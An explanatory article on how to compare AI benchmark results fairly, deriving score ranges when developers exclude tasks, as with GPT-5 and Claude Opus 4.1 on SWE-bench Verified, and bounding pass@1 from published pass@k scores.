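In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, two days after Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5's apparent lead of 0.4 points comes from scores on different sets of tasks. OpenAI left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, whereas Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) gives a score for all 500 and notes that OpenAI's scores cover only 477. To compare the two models, a reader needs to know what GPT-5 could have scored on all 500 tasks.

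### The lowest and highest possible scores

A model that scores s on n tasks has passed ns of them. If the complete benchmark has N tasks, the model might have failed all N − n excluded tasks or passed them all. Its score on the full denominator therefore lies between two values:

lowest = ns / N

highest = (ns + N − n) / N

The distance between them is (N − n)/N, which is the share of the benchmark that the developer left out.

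Averaged over OpenAI's runs, GPT-5 passed 0.749 × 477 = 357.3 tasks. If it would have failed all 23 omitted tasks, its full score is 357.3/500, or 71.5%. If it would have passed them all, its full score is 380.3/500, or 76.1%. The range is 4.6 points wide (23/500). Allowing for the rounding of 74.9% lowers the bottom to 71.4% and leaves the top at 76.1%.

Economists face the same problem in surveys. If 477 of 500 people answer a yes-or-no question, the other 23 might all have said yes or all have said no, so the true share of yeses could lie anywhere in a range 4.6 points wide. The economist Charles Manski developed a general approach to such cases called partial identification, which uses data and believable assumptions to narrow an unknown quantity to a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from statistical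 imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Running GPT-5 a hundred more times on the 477 tasks would make the 74.9% more precise, but the range for the full set would still be 4.6 points wide. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that only different data, such as data with fewer missing answers, would narrow it.

The usual objection is that the ranges are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 and abandoned them for this reason. If 30% of people don't answer a survey, the range is 30 points wide. Benchmark exclusions are often much smaller, so the bounds are more likely to show which model scored higher. ProgramBench is one exception, because Anthropic dropped 34 of its 200 tasks and the range is 17 points wide.

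### Counting exclusions as failures, ignoring them, or giving the range

Developers usually either count excluded tasks as failures or ignore them. The table shows how much this choice changes the scores of five models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Tasks counted | Exclusions as failures | Exclusions ignored | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 71.5% | 74.9% | 71.5–76.1% |
| o3 | 477 | 65.9% | 69.1% | 65.9–70.5% |
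| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 52.1% | 54.6% | 52.1–56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 62.3% | 63.7% | 62.3–64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

Counting unscored tasks as failures assumes that the model would have solved none of them. This gives a lower bound on the score, but it penalises the model for faults in its developer's test infrastructure. Ignoring the unscored tasks assumes that the model would have solved them at the same rate as the others. That is reasonable if they were excluded for reasons unrelated to difficulty, but wrong if they are unusually hard or easy.

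The range needs neither assumption. A reader can add one to get a narrower answer, but *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes Manski's principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. It seems best to report the full range first and then show how each assumption changes it.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) reports scores with two different denominators. The standard score, 62.3%, covers all 500 tasks and counts the 11 that didn't work on Anthropic's systems as failures, to match the official leaderboard. The "high compute" score, for which the model made several attempts and a scoring model chose one, is 70.3% and covers only the other 489 tasks. Anthropic also reports a standard score of 63.7% on those 489 tasks, so the gain from the extra computing is 6.6 points. Subtracting 62.3% from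 70.3% would give 8.0 points, of which 1.4 come from the change of denominator.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* also reports the table's 52.1% for GPT-4.1, which counts the omitted tasks as failures, an approach OpenAI calls conservative. OpenAI's GPT-5 page for developers also discloses the omission but doesn't give an adjusted score. Counting the omitted tasks as failures gives GPT-5 a score of 71.5%, three points below Opus 4.1.

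Even the full range is sometimes enough to rank two models. GPT-5's lowest possible score, 71.5%, is above o3's highest, 70.5%. When a developer has scored both models on the same subset, a quicker check is to convert the lead into tasks and compare it with the number of omitted tasks. GPT-5 leads o3 by 5.8 points, or 27.7 of the 477 tasks. That is more than the 23 omitted tasks, so GPT-5 would stay ahead even if o3 had solved all of them and GPT-5 none. o3 leads o4-mini by only one point, or 4.8 tasks, so its lead isn't guaranteed on the full 500.

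### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1

Opus 4.1's score of 74.5% falls inside GPT-5's range of 71.5% to 76.1%, so these figures don't show which model did better on the full benchmark. Opus 4.1 leads by 3.0 points if the omitted tasks count as failures, but GPT-5 leads by 0.4 points if they are ignored, a gap that may be too small to distinguish from noise.

It helps to calculate how well GPT-5 would have to do on the omitted tasks to draw level. If the rival's score on the full set is r, the break-even rate is

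(Nr − ns) / (N − n)

Opus 4.1 passed 372.5 tasks on average and GPT-5 passed 357.3, so GPT-5 would have to pass another 15.2 of the 23 excluded tasks, or 66%, to match Opus 4.1. Because the two published scores are rounded, the true break-even rate could be anywhere from 64% to 68%.

GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the tasks that OpenAI counted. It keeps its lead if the 23 tasks OpenAI excluded are about as hard, but loses it if they are moderately harder, so that GPT-5 would solve only 60% of them.

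Even a plausible assumption may not settle which model scored higher. If the omitted tasks are no easier for GPT-5 than the rest, the top of its range falls from 76.1% to 74.9%, but the range still includes Opus 4.1's score. To conclude that Opus 4.1 is ahead, a reader needs a reason to believe that GPT-5 would solve less than about 64% of the omitted tasks.

### Evidence about the 23 tasks

OpenAI named the 23 excluded tasks, which come from eight of the benchmark's 12 open-source software projects. Seven are from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, four are from the documentation tool Sphinx, and the rest are from six other projects. One would expect clusters like these if the tasks were excluded because particular pieces of old software were hard to install.

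Anthropic's list of 11 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports this explanation. Only four of them are among the 23 tasks OpenAI omitted. Anthropic had checked that the human-written solution passed the tests for every task it didn't list, so the other 19 worked on Anthropic's computers. Most of the tasks OpenAI omitted were therefore solvable in principle, and assuming a success rate of zero looks too harsh.

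The latest models' scores support the same conclusion. When Vals AI tested Claude Opus 5 on all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15. It must therefore have solved at least eight of OpenAI's 23 excluded tasks, even if all 15 failures were among them. This helps check whether the tasks work, but Claude Opus 5 was released about a year after GPT-5, so its score is a poor guide to how many GPT-5 would have solved.

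The most direct evidence is OpenAI's own later score for GPT-5, which was 72.8% in September 2025, after OpenAI had fixed its systems. *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the same score, at high reasoning effort, as an average over all 500 problems. That equals 364 passes, 6.7 more than the 357.3 from the launch test. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved about seven of the 23 excluded tasks, or 29%, far below the break-even rate.

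However, the set-up may well have changed too. In the launch test, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. For the later test, OpenAI describes the models' file-editing tool but doesn't mention the prompt. Small differences in set-up have a large effect on this subtraction because one percentage point on the 477 tasks equals 4.8 tasks. If the later set-up lowered GPT-5's score on the original tasks by one point, the implied number of omitted tasks solved would rise from about seven to between 11 and 12. A fall of 1.8 points, to 73.1%, would raise the implied success rate on the omitted tasks to the break-even rate.

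The 72.8% is more reliable than any figure calculated from it because it was measured directly on the full set of tasks. It is 1.7 points below Opus 4.1's score, so Opus 4.1 was probably ahead on the complete benchmark, although each company used its own harness.

One outside comparison also favours Opus 4.1, but weakly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for both models on the same random subset of 50 tasks, with the same harness. Opus 4.1 solved 54% and GPT-5 solved 46%, a difference of four tasks. GPT-5 ran at medium effort in this comparison, whereas its 74.9% came from high effort.

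### Looking up item-level results

With item-level results, a reader can see how other systems did on the omitted tasks. The sources for SWE-bench Verified are unusually good. Stanford's AIMS lab has released a table of 134 systems by 500 tasks, with 67,000 individual results. The benchmark's maintainers also keep a public store of logs from leaderboard entries, from which *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) collected 9,374 attempts by 19 agents. To use such data for GPT-5, a reader would:

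1. Select systems whose score on all 500 tasks is close to GPT-5's, for example between 70% and 78%.
2. Count how many of the 23 omitted tasks each one solved.
3. Add the lowest and highest of these counts to GPT-5's 357.3 passes and divide by 500.

Suppose that five such systems solved 8, 9, 11, 12 and 14 of the tasks (invented counts). GPT-5's range would narrow to between 73.1% and 74.3%, and Opus 4.1 would score higher than GPT-5 across that whole range. If the counts ran from 12 to 19 instead, it would still be unclear which model scored higher. The narrower range depends on the assumption that GPT-5 resembles the chosen systems, so it belongs in the disclosure record next to the full range, with the assumption stated.

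Overall scores matter when choosing systems to estimate how hard the omitted tasks are. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists 107 leaderboard entries with their scores and, for many of them, the family of the underlying model. Many of the 2024 entries solved less than half of the benchmark, so using them would make the omitted tasks look too hard for GPT-5. Systems that share a model family also aren't independent evidence, since five entries built on one Claude model may all fail the same task for the same reason.

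The logs also have gaps. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 48 leaderboard entries that used the same simple harness. Of these, 41 had results for individual tasks, and one of those covered only 441 tasks. Two entries had recorded results that were not within a point of the published score. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, three of the 19 agents lack some attempts because of timeouts or faults in the test systems. A reader should therefore add up a file's passes and compare the total with the published score before using the file.

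Missing attempts are especially likely to mislead here because the tasks that failed to run for OpenAI may not have run for others either. If a log marks a crashed task as unsolved, the task will look hard. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's developers have fixed many such faults over time, so recent entries are more trustworthy than old ones on these tasks.

Difficulty ratings offer a rougher check. Vals AI groups the 500 tasks by how long they take to complete. In its test, GPT-5 solved 84% of tasks under 15 minutes, 65% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 26% of those between one and four hours. It scored only 69.0% overall there, so these rates are probably a little low for OpenAI's harness. Even so, the break-even rate of 66% is close to GPT-5's rate on the middle group. GPT-5 has a good chance of keeping its lead if most of the 23 excluded tasks are in the shortest group,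 but it would probably lose it if a handful of them are long.

### Rescoring the rival instead

A reader can also estimate Opus 4.1's score on the 477 tasks that OpenAI counted, rather than GPT-5's score on all 500. Opus 4.1 passed 372.5 tasks on average, and up to 23 of those passes could have been on the omitted tasks. Its score on the 477 tasks is therefore between 349.5/477 (73.3%) and 372.5/477 (78.1%). GPT-5's 74.9% is inside that range, so it is again unclear which model scored higher.

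The threshold is the same as before but now applies to Opus 4.1. If Opus 4.1 solved 15 or fewer of the omitted tasks, it is ahead on the common set; otherwise, GPT-5 is ahead. This approach has the advantage that Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 on those tasks, so its item-level results would give the exact answer. OpenAI never scored GPT-5 on them, so no file from the launch test could show how it did. Results for Opus 4.1 from another harness would give only an estimate.

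This route gives a slightly different comparison because it covers only the tasks that both developers managed to run. That is often good enough for ranking two models, but it becomes less satisfactory with more developers, because each may exclude different tasks. OpenAI's list and Anthropic's list for Claude 3.7 Sonnet together exclude 30 different tasks, so models scored on those two sets have only 470 tasks in common.

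Comparing models on the common set is better when the excluded tasks are truly broken. For example, adding back ProgramBench's 34 dropped tasks would mostly measure how each model copes with faulty tests. A rival model's score on the same 166 tasks would be more informative.

### The case for ignoring exclusions

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without 16 tasks that don't work reliably on its systems, and argues that leaving them out makes almost no difference to scores. As evidence, it recalculated GPT-5 mini's result on a public leaderboard where every model uses the same simple harness. The model scored 59.9% with the 16 tasks and 59.8% without them.

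The granularity check suggests that Epoch AI swapped these two numbers. A single run of 500 tasks can't give 59.9%, and a single run of 484 can't give 59.8%, but 299 out of 500 is 59.8% and 290 out of 484 is 59.9%. GPT-5 mini would then have solved nine of the 16 excluded tasks, or 56%, which is close to its success rate on the others. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect the argument, since the difference is 0.1 points either way.

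In Epoch AI's worst case, a model solves every counted task and none of the 16 excluded ones, so it scores 100% on the subset and 96.8% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI expects the real difference to be far smaller, because 11 of the 16 tasks had at least one successful run on the same leaderboard.

This is a good reason to leave Epoch AI's own rankings unchanged. Epoch AI omits the same 16 tasks for every model, and most readers don't care about a tenth of a point. The ends of a range are extreme cases, since a model that solves three-quarters of a benchmark is unlikely to fail all 23 tasks that someone else left out.

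But the result comes from one model and one list of tasks, and it doesn't apply to the comparison between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. OpenAI left out more tasks than Epoch AI did, and the gap between the two models is only 0.4 points. GPT-5's later score on all 500 tasks is 2.1 points below its score on 477, a difference about 20 times the effect Epoch AI found for GPT-5 mini. Changes in the set-up may explain some of that difference, but it would be risky to assume they explain nearly all of it.

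The possible error also becomes more lopsided as scores rise. Ignoring exclusions can overstate the full score by at most s(N − n)/N and understate it by at most (1 − s)(N − n)/N. GPT-5's score could be up to 3.4 points too high or up to 1.2 points too low. With the same 23 tasks missing, a score of 97% could be up to 4.5 points too high or up to 0.1 points too low.

A reader can ignore exclusions when the gap between two models is larger than the width of the range. When the gap is smaller, the reader can use the break-even rate to decide whether to look for item-level results. If that rate is near 0% or 100%, only very unusual excluded tasks could change the order. If it is near the model's ordinary success rate, as with GPT-5, either model could rank higher.

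### A benchmark near its ceiling

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests for 49 of the flawed tasks rejected working solutions that weren't written in a particular way, and the tests for another 26 checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

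The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit.

A developer might reasonably want to drop the flawed tasks, but doing so would raise scores sharply because models tend to fail them. Suppose a model passes 375 of 500 tasks, or 75%, including 22 of the 82 flawed ones. On the remaining 418 tasks, it would score 353/418, or 84.4%. A reader who had only the second score could only place the first between 70.6% and 87.0%, a range of 16.4 points, so a developer that drops flawed tasks should publish both scores.

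The audit also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem statement, for some tasks. This may help explain why scores kept rising despite the flawed tests. When OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, the best reported score was 80.9%. In the Vals AI results from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

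When scores are this high, excluded tasks can outnumber failures. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, fewer than the 23 that OpenAI used to omit. Its score on the old 477-task subset could be anywhere from 96.9%, if none of the 15 were among the omitted tasks, to 100%, if all of them were. Conversely, a score of 97.0% on the subset could correspond to anything from 92.5% to 97.1% on the full set, a range that contains all of the top nine results on the Vals AI leaderboard.

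OpenAI recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, which needs a different choice of denominator. It has 1,865 tasks, but only 731 are in the public set, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The sensible full denominator is those 731 tasks, which every developer can run and on which OpenAI reports its scores. Treating the other 1,134 as exclusions would turn OpenAI's 57.7% for GPT-5.4 into a range of 22.6% to 83.4%, which is too wide to be useful. The record should name the benchmark as "SWE-bench Pro, public set". Tasks excluded from that set still need the usual treatment. If a developer left out 23 of the 731, the range would be 3.1 points wide.

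## Bounding pass@1 from a reported pass@k

Readers can't directly compare a pass@1 score with a pass@k score, even on the same tasks, because pass@k counts a task as solved when any of k attempts succeeds. OpenAI, for example, has used pass@12 in some of its cybersecurity tests. A pass@k score can't be converted exactly to pass@1, but simple algebra gives a range for the pass@1, and one or two more facts from the same document can narrow that range considerably.

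### The estimator

With only k attempts at each task, a measured pass@k can change a good deal from one repetition to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore made 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100. If the model succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, their estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

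Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task and the developer wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that this estimate is correct on average. Each set of five is a fair sample of five attempts, and averaging over all the sets doesn't change the expected result.

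Using the observed success rate of 20% directly gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67.2%, but Chen and colleagues warn that this method is biased downward. The errors don't cancel because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

When m equals k, the estimator gives 1 for any task with a success and 0 for the rest, so the published score is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once.

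### Why an average can't be inverted

For a single task with known m and k, a reader could calculate c from the estimate. But a published score is an average over many tasks, and very different sets of success rates can have the same average.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a model with a 20% chance of solving each of three-quarters of the tasks and an 80% chance of solving each of the rest. Its pass@1 is 35%. Working out pass@5 for each kind of task and averaging by the share of tasks gives 75.4%. Applying the pass@5 formula to the 35% average instead gives 88.4%, which is much too high. Working backwards from 75.4% as if all the tasks were equally hard gives a pass@1 of 24.5%, which is much too low.

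Their experiment compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on customer-service and similar business tasks. The training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points in each of five scenarios, but the two versions were almost indistinguishable on pass@20, so a reader who saw only the pass@20 scores would have missed the improvement.

Pass@k reveals less about pass@1 when k is high because it then depends mainly on whether a model has some small chance of solving each task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that pass@k equals a weighted average, over thresholds τ from 0 to 1, of the share of tasks whose success rate is at least τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. For pass@12, 93% of the weight falls on thresholds below 20%. Raising a task's success rate from 40% to 90% adds 50 points to its contribution to pass@1 but only 0.2 points to its contribution to pass@12.

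### Deriving the bounds

Let P_k be the pass@k score as a fraction, with pᵢ again the chance of success in one attempt at task i. If attempts are independent, the lower bound takes four steps:

1. The chance that all k attempts at task i fail is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
2. Averaging over tasks gives the share that the model fails to solve, so 1 − P_k is the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
3. The curve xᵏ bends upwards, so the average of several kth powers is at least the kth power of their average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. It means that 1 − P_k is at least (1 − pass@1)ᵏ.
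4. Taking the kth root of both sides and rearranging gives pass@1 ≥ 1 − (1 − P_k)^(1/k).

The upper bound is simpler. Extra attempts can't make a task less likely to be solved, so pass@1 is at most P_k. Together:

1 − (1 − P_k)^(1/k) ≤ pass@1 ≤ P_k

Pass@1 equals the lower bound when every task is equally hard. It equals the upper bound when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, because extra attempts then solve no more tasks.

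For a pass@12 of 83.9%, the lower end of the range is 1 − 0.161^(1/12), or 14.1%, and the upper end is 83.9%. The range widens as k increases. With the same 83.9%, the lower end would be 59.9% for pass@2, 30.6% for pass@5 and 1.8% for pass@100.

### True rates and observed attempts

The 14.1% lower bound applies to true success rates, which a developer can only estimate. If the developer made exactly 12 attempts per task, the reported 83.9% is an estimate of the true pass@12 and may be too high by chance. The pass@1 observed in those attempts could also be below 14.1%.

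Every task counted as solved had at least one success in 12 attempts, so the observed pass@1 is at least 83.9%/12, or 7.0%. The general lower bound is P_k/k, which also holds when the developer made more than k attempts and used the estimator. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives the matching inequality for true rates, that pass@k for one task is at most k times its single-attempt success rate. For true rates, this lower bound is weaker than the Jensen bound.

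The difference matters most when the model solved every task, because the formula then gives 1 − 0^(1/k), or 100%. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at a ten-task benchmark's tasks. With 12 attempts at each task, it will solve all ten 87% of the time, and the formula will then put its pass@1 at 100% instead of 30%. The formula is also very sensitive just below a pass@12 of 100%. A pass@12 of 99% gives a lower end of 31.9%, and 99.9% gives 43.8%. For a reported pass@12 of 100%, the safe range for the observed pass@1 is 8.3% to 100%.

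A reader who wants a lower bound on the true pass@1 can allow for sampling error before taking the root. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) does this when forecasting pass@k at larger values of k. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks with no success, then applies Jensen's inequality to the endpoints. The same method works in the other direction, from pass@k to pass@1. If 83.9% was 26 of 31 tasks, the interval for the unsolved share extends up to 33.7%, which lowers the bound on pass@1 from 14.1% to 8.7%. For ten solved tasks out of ten, the bound falls from 100% to 9.3%. The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, which is only roughly true of most benchmarks.

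The Jensen bound also assumes that attempts are independent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes methods in which the model learns from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after seeing an error message. With such methods, later attempts may succeed more often than the first, so the Jensen bound can put first-attempt pass@1 too high. The P_k/k floor still holds for the share of attempts that succeeded, because it relies only on counting successes.

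### Adding a second published figure

A score at a second value of k can narrow the range sharply. Suppose the developer also reports a pass@4 of 72.7%. By itself, that score would put pass@1 between 27.7% and 72.7%. Together, the two scores put pass@1 between about 33% and 67%, a range less than half as wide as the one from the first score alone.

The new top of the range comes from a model that always solves some tasks and has one low success rate on all the others. If j is the smaller number of attempts and k the larger, that common rate of failure is

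r = [(1 − P_k) / (1 − P_j)]^(1/(k − j))

and the highest possible pass@1 is 1 − (1 − P_j)/rʲ⁻¹. The bottom comes from a model that never solves some tasks and has the same success rate on all the others. A spreadsheet's goal-seek function can find the rate that fits both scores.

Chen and colleagues reported a pass@10 of 46.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3% for Codex-12B, the model they trained further to make Codex-S. The pass@100 alone limits pass@1 to between 1.3% and 72.3%, and the two scores together narrow the range to between 7.2% and 43.2%. The published pass@1 was 28.8%, which is inside both ranges. This isn't a clean test, because a bound applies only to the settings behind the pass@k score, and the published scores may come from different sampling temperatures.

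### Adding tasks the model never solves

Tasks that the model can't solve at all also raise the lower end. If u is the share of such tasks, the pass@k on the remaining tasks is P_k/(1 − u), and the lower bound becomes

(1 − u) × [1 − (1 − P_k/(1 − u))^(1/k)]

If a model's pass@12 is 83.9%, its pass@1 is at least 14.1%. This lower bound rises to 18.1% if 10% of the tasks are known to be impossible for the model, and to 25.8% if 15% are.

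The value of u has to come from evidence other than the same 12 attempts, such as a much longer series of attempts or a missing file that makes a task impossible to complete. The model failed 16.1% of tasks in all 12 attempts, but this figure is just 100% minus the reported 83.9%, so it adds no information. Setting u to 16.1% would be a mistake and would collapse the whole range to 83.9%. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, a task with no observed successes may still have a success rate above zero. A model with a 10% chance on each attempt would fail all 12 about 28% of the time.

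### Assuming a distribution of difficulty

A reader who wants a single estimate has to assume something about how success rates vary across tasks. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It can describe tasks of similar difficulty, an even spread, or a U shape in which the model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Its average, and so its pass@1, is α/(α + β). Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give the formula for pass@k:

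1 − pass@k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × ... × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is U-shaped, the product of the 12 fractions is 0.161. Pass@12 is therefore 83.9%, and pass@1 is 50%.

That 50% depends heavily on the choice of curve. Beta(1, 2.3) and Beta(0.2, 0.078) also give a pass@12 of 83.9%, but the first gives a pass@1 of 30% and the second about 72%. One published score can't determine both parameters of a Beta distribution, but with a second score the reader can solve for them. For example, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives a pass@4 of 72.7%, while Beta(1, 2.3) gives 63.5%.

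Research on repeated sampling offers some evidence on whether the Beta shape is realistic. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) studied how scores rise over thousands of attempts, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explained why they rise slowly. The chance of failing every attempt at any one task shrinks exponentially, but a benchmark may contain a few tasks with such tiny success rates that they remain unsolved for a very long time. Schaeffer and colleagues had to add a third parameter to their curves because an ordinary Beta distribution always allows success rates up to 100%, and some of the models rarely succeeded more than 1% or 10% of the time on any task.

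Kazdan and colleagues later found that an ordinary Beta distribution worked well when fitted directly to the number of successes on each task. They tested it on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data, using 10,000 attempts per problem as the reference. Its predictions were closer to the true pass@k than those of two earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted scores above 100%. They note that the predictions could still be wrong even with unlimited data, because the real success rates may not follow a Beta distribution.

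Tironi and colleagues ran a broader test on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, allowing each fit to mix up to four Beta curves. A single curve was best by a standard statistical criterion in 95% of the fits. From five attempts per task, they predicted two measures over 60 attempts, the chance that all 60 succeed and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. The average error was 4.8 and 6.6 points on two sets of contest math problems and 1.4 points on science questions, compared with 13 to 15 points for the biased shortcut. But with only 30 tasks, their 95% intervals for pass@60 were about 25 points wide.

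Singh and Singh found errors in both directions when they fitted Beta curves to data from the *Large Language Monkeys* study. For two Llama models on competition mathematics, the curves predicted that 8.7% and 4.3% of tasks would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with 6.6% and 3.0% in the reference data. On grade-school mathematics, the curve predicted 0.001%, compared with 0.21% in the reference data. One task with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts accounted for nearly all the failures, and a smooth curve fitted to the easier tasks gave almost no weight to tasks that hard. This underestimate is large as a ratio but changes the score by only about 0.2 percentage points.

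*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) suggests supplementing the Beta curve with a separate group of tasks whose success rate is zero when a benchmark has many tasks that a model almost never solves. A reader could do the same, but would need a third published fact to set the size of that group.

All of these researchers had the number of successes on every task and mostly wanted to predict pass@k at higher values of k, where the hardest tasks matter most. Someone working back to pass@1 has only one or two averages, and the easier tasks matter more, so good forecasts at k = 1,000 only indirectly support using the method this way. For Codex-12B, the Beta curve that fits the published pass@10 and pass@100 gives a pass@1 of about 15%, roughly half the published 28.8%. The error may arise because the scores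 were measured at different temperatures, or because the curve is the wrong shape.

### A test on ExpertCrowd-SWE

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) allows a more direct test. Its benchmark has 100 software tasks written by engineers, and seven models each tried every task five times. The graders give partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% across all runs and 80.9% when only its best run on each task counted. The graders' scores determine which run is best, so the higher score corresponds to pass@5, not to the score of a selector that has to guess.

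The bounds also work for partial credit. A score of 0.7 counts as a pass at every pass mark up to 0.7 and a fail at every higher one, and the Jensen argument applies when averaged over all pass marks. From 80.9%, the formula gives a range of 28.2% to 80.9% for the average score, which includes the true 67.3%. The ranges also hold for GPT-6 Astra (22.1% to 71.4%, true average 63.7%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (19.7% to 66.7%, true average 46.5%). All three averages are in the upper part of their range, probably because partial credit is fairly steady from run to run, and a model that scored the same every time would be at the top of its range.

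A stricter test counts only runs that earned full credit. Vrdoljak and colleagues report how many tasks each model solved at least once and how many it solved all five times. The second number narrows the possible range for pass@1. Opus 5.5 solved 47 of the 100 tasks at least once and nine every time, so it solved the other 38 between one and four times each. Its observed pass@1 is therefore between (9 + 38 × 1/5)/100 and (9 + 38 × 4/5)/100, or between 16.6% and 39.4%.

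| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all five times | Range from the formula | Range from both counts | Actual pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 | 11.9–47.0% | 16.6–39.4% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 | 8.5–36.0% | 19.2–31.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 1 | 5.6–25.0% | 5.8–20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (99 tasks) | 9 | 1 | 1.9–9.1% | 2.6–7.5% | 3.8% |
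| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9 | 0 | 1.9–9.0% | 1.8–7.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 5 | 0 | 1.02–5.0% | 1.0–4.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 0.8–4.0% | 0.8–3.2% | 1.0% |

Qwen 3.8 Max's pass@1 of 1.0% is just below the Jensen bound of 1.02%. The model solved five tasks and had five successes in 500 runs, so it solved each of those tasks exactly once, the minimum possible. The violation is tiny, but it confirms that only P_k/k is a guaranteed lower bound for observed results.

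The midpoint of the formula's range would be a poor estimate of pass@1. Astra's actual pass@1 is slightly above the middle of its range, while Fable 5.1's is near the bottom. Fable 5.1 solved 25 tasks at least once but only one of them reliably, so retries helped it much more than they helped Astra.

A Beta distribution fitted to both the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved all five times estimates pass@1 well. It gives about 26% for Opus 5.5, 25% for Astra and 10% for Fable 5.1, compared with actual figures of 26.6%, 23.4% and 8.6%. With only the first share, the estimate depends on the shape the reader assumes. Setting α to 1, for example, gives 15% for Opus 5.5. A Beta estimate based on a single pass@k therefore belongs in the disclosure record only alongside the full range and the assumed parameters.

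### Comparing in the other direction

If a rival has a published pass@1, it is safer to leave the first model's pass@k as it is and work out what the rival's pass@k could be. The same inequality, rearranged, gives

pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ

If one model has a pass@12 of 83.9%, a second model with a pass@1 of 85% is ahead, because its pass@12 can't be lower than 85%. If the second model's pass@1 is 10%, it is behind, because its pass@12 is at most 1 − 0.9¹², or 71.8%. If its pass@1 is between 14.1% and 83.9%, these two scores don't determine which model is ahead.

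Calculating the highest pass@12 that the rival's pass@1 allows gives the same cut-offs as before, but avoids the error at 100%. If the first model solved all ten tasks on a small benchmark, inverting its score would put it ahead of every rival with a pass@1 below 100%. But a rival with a pass@1 of 50% could have a pass@12 as high as 99.98%, so the comparison correctly remains open. Small errors in the rival's pass@1 matter when the first model's pass@12 is near the upper limit. At a pass@1 of 10%, each extra point raises that limit by almost four points.

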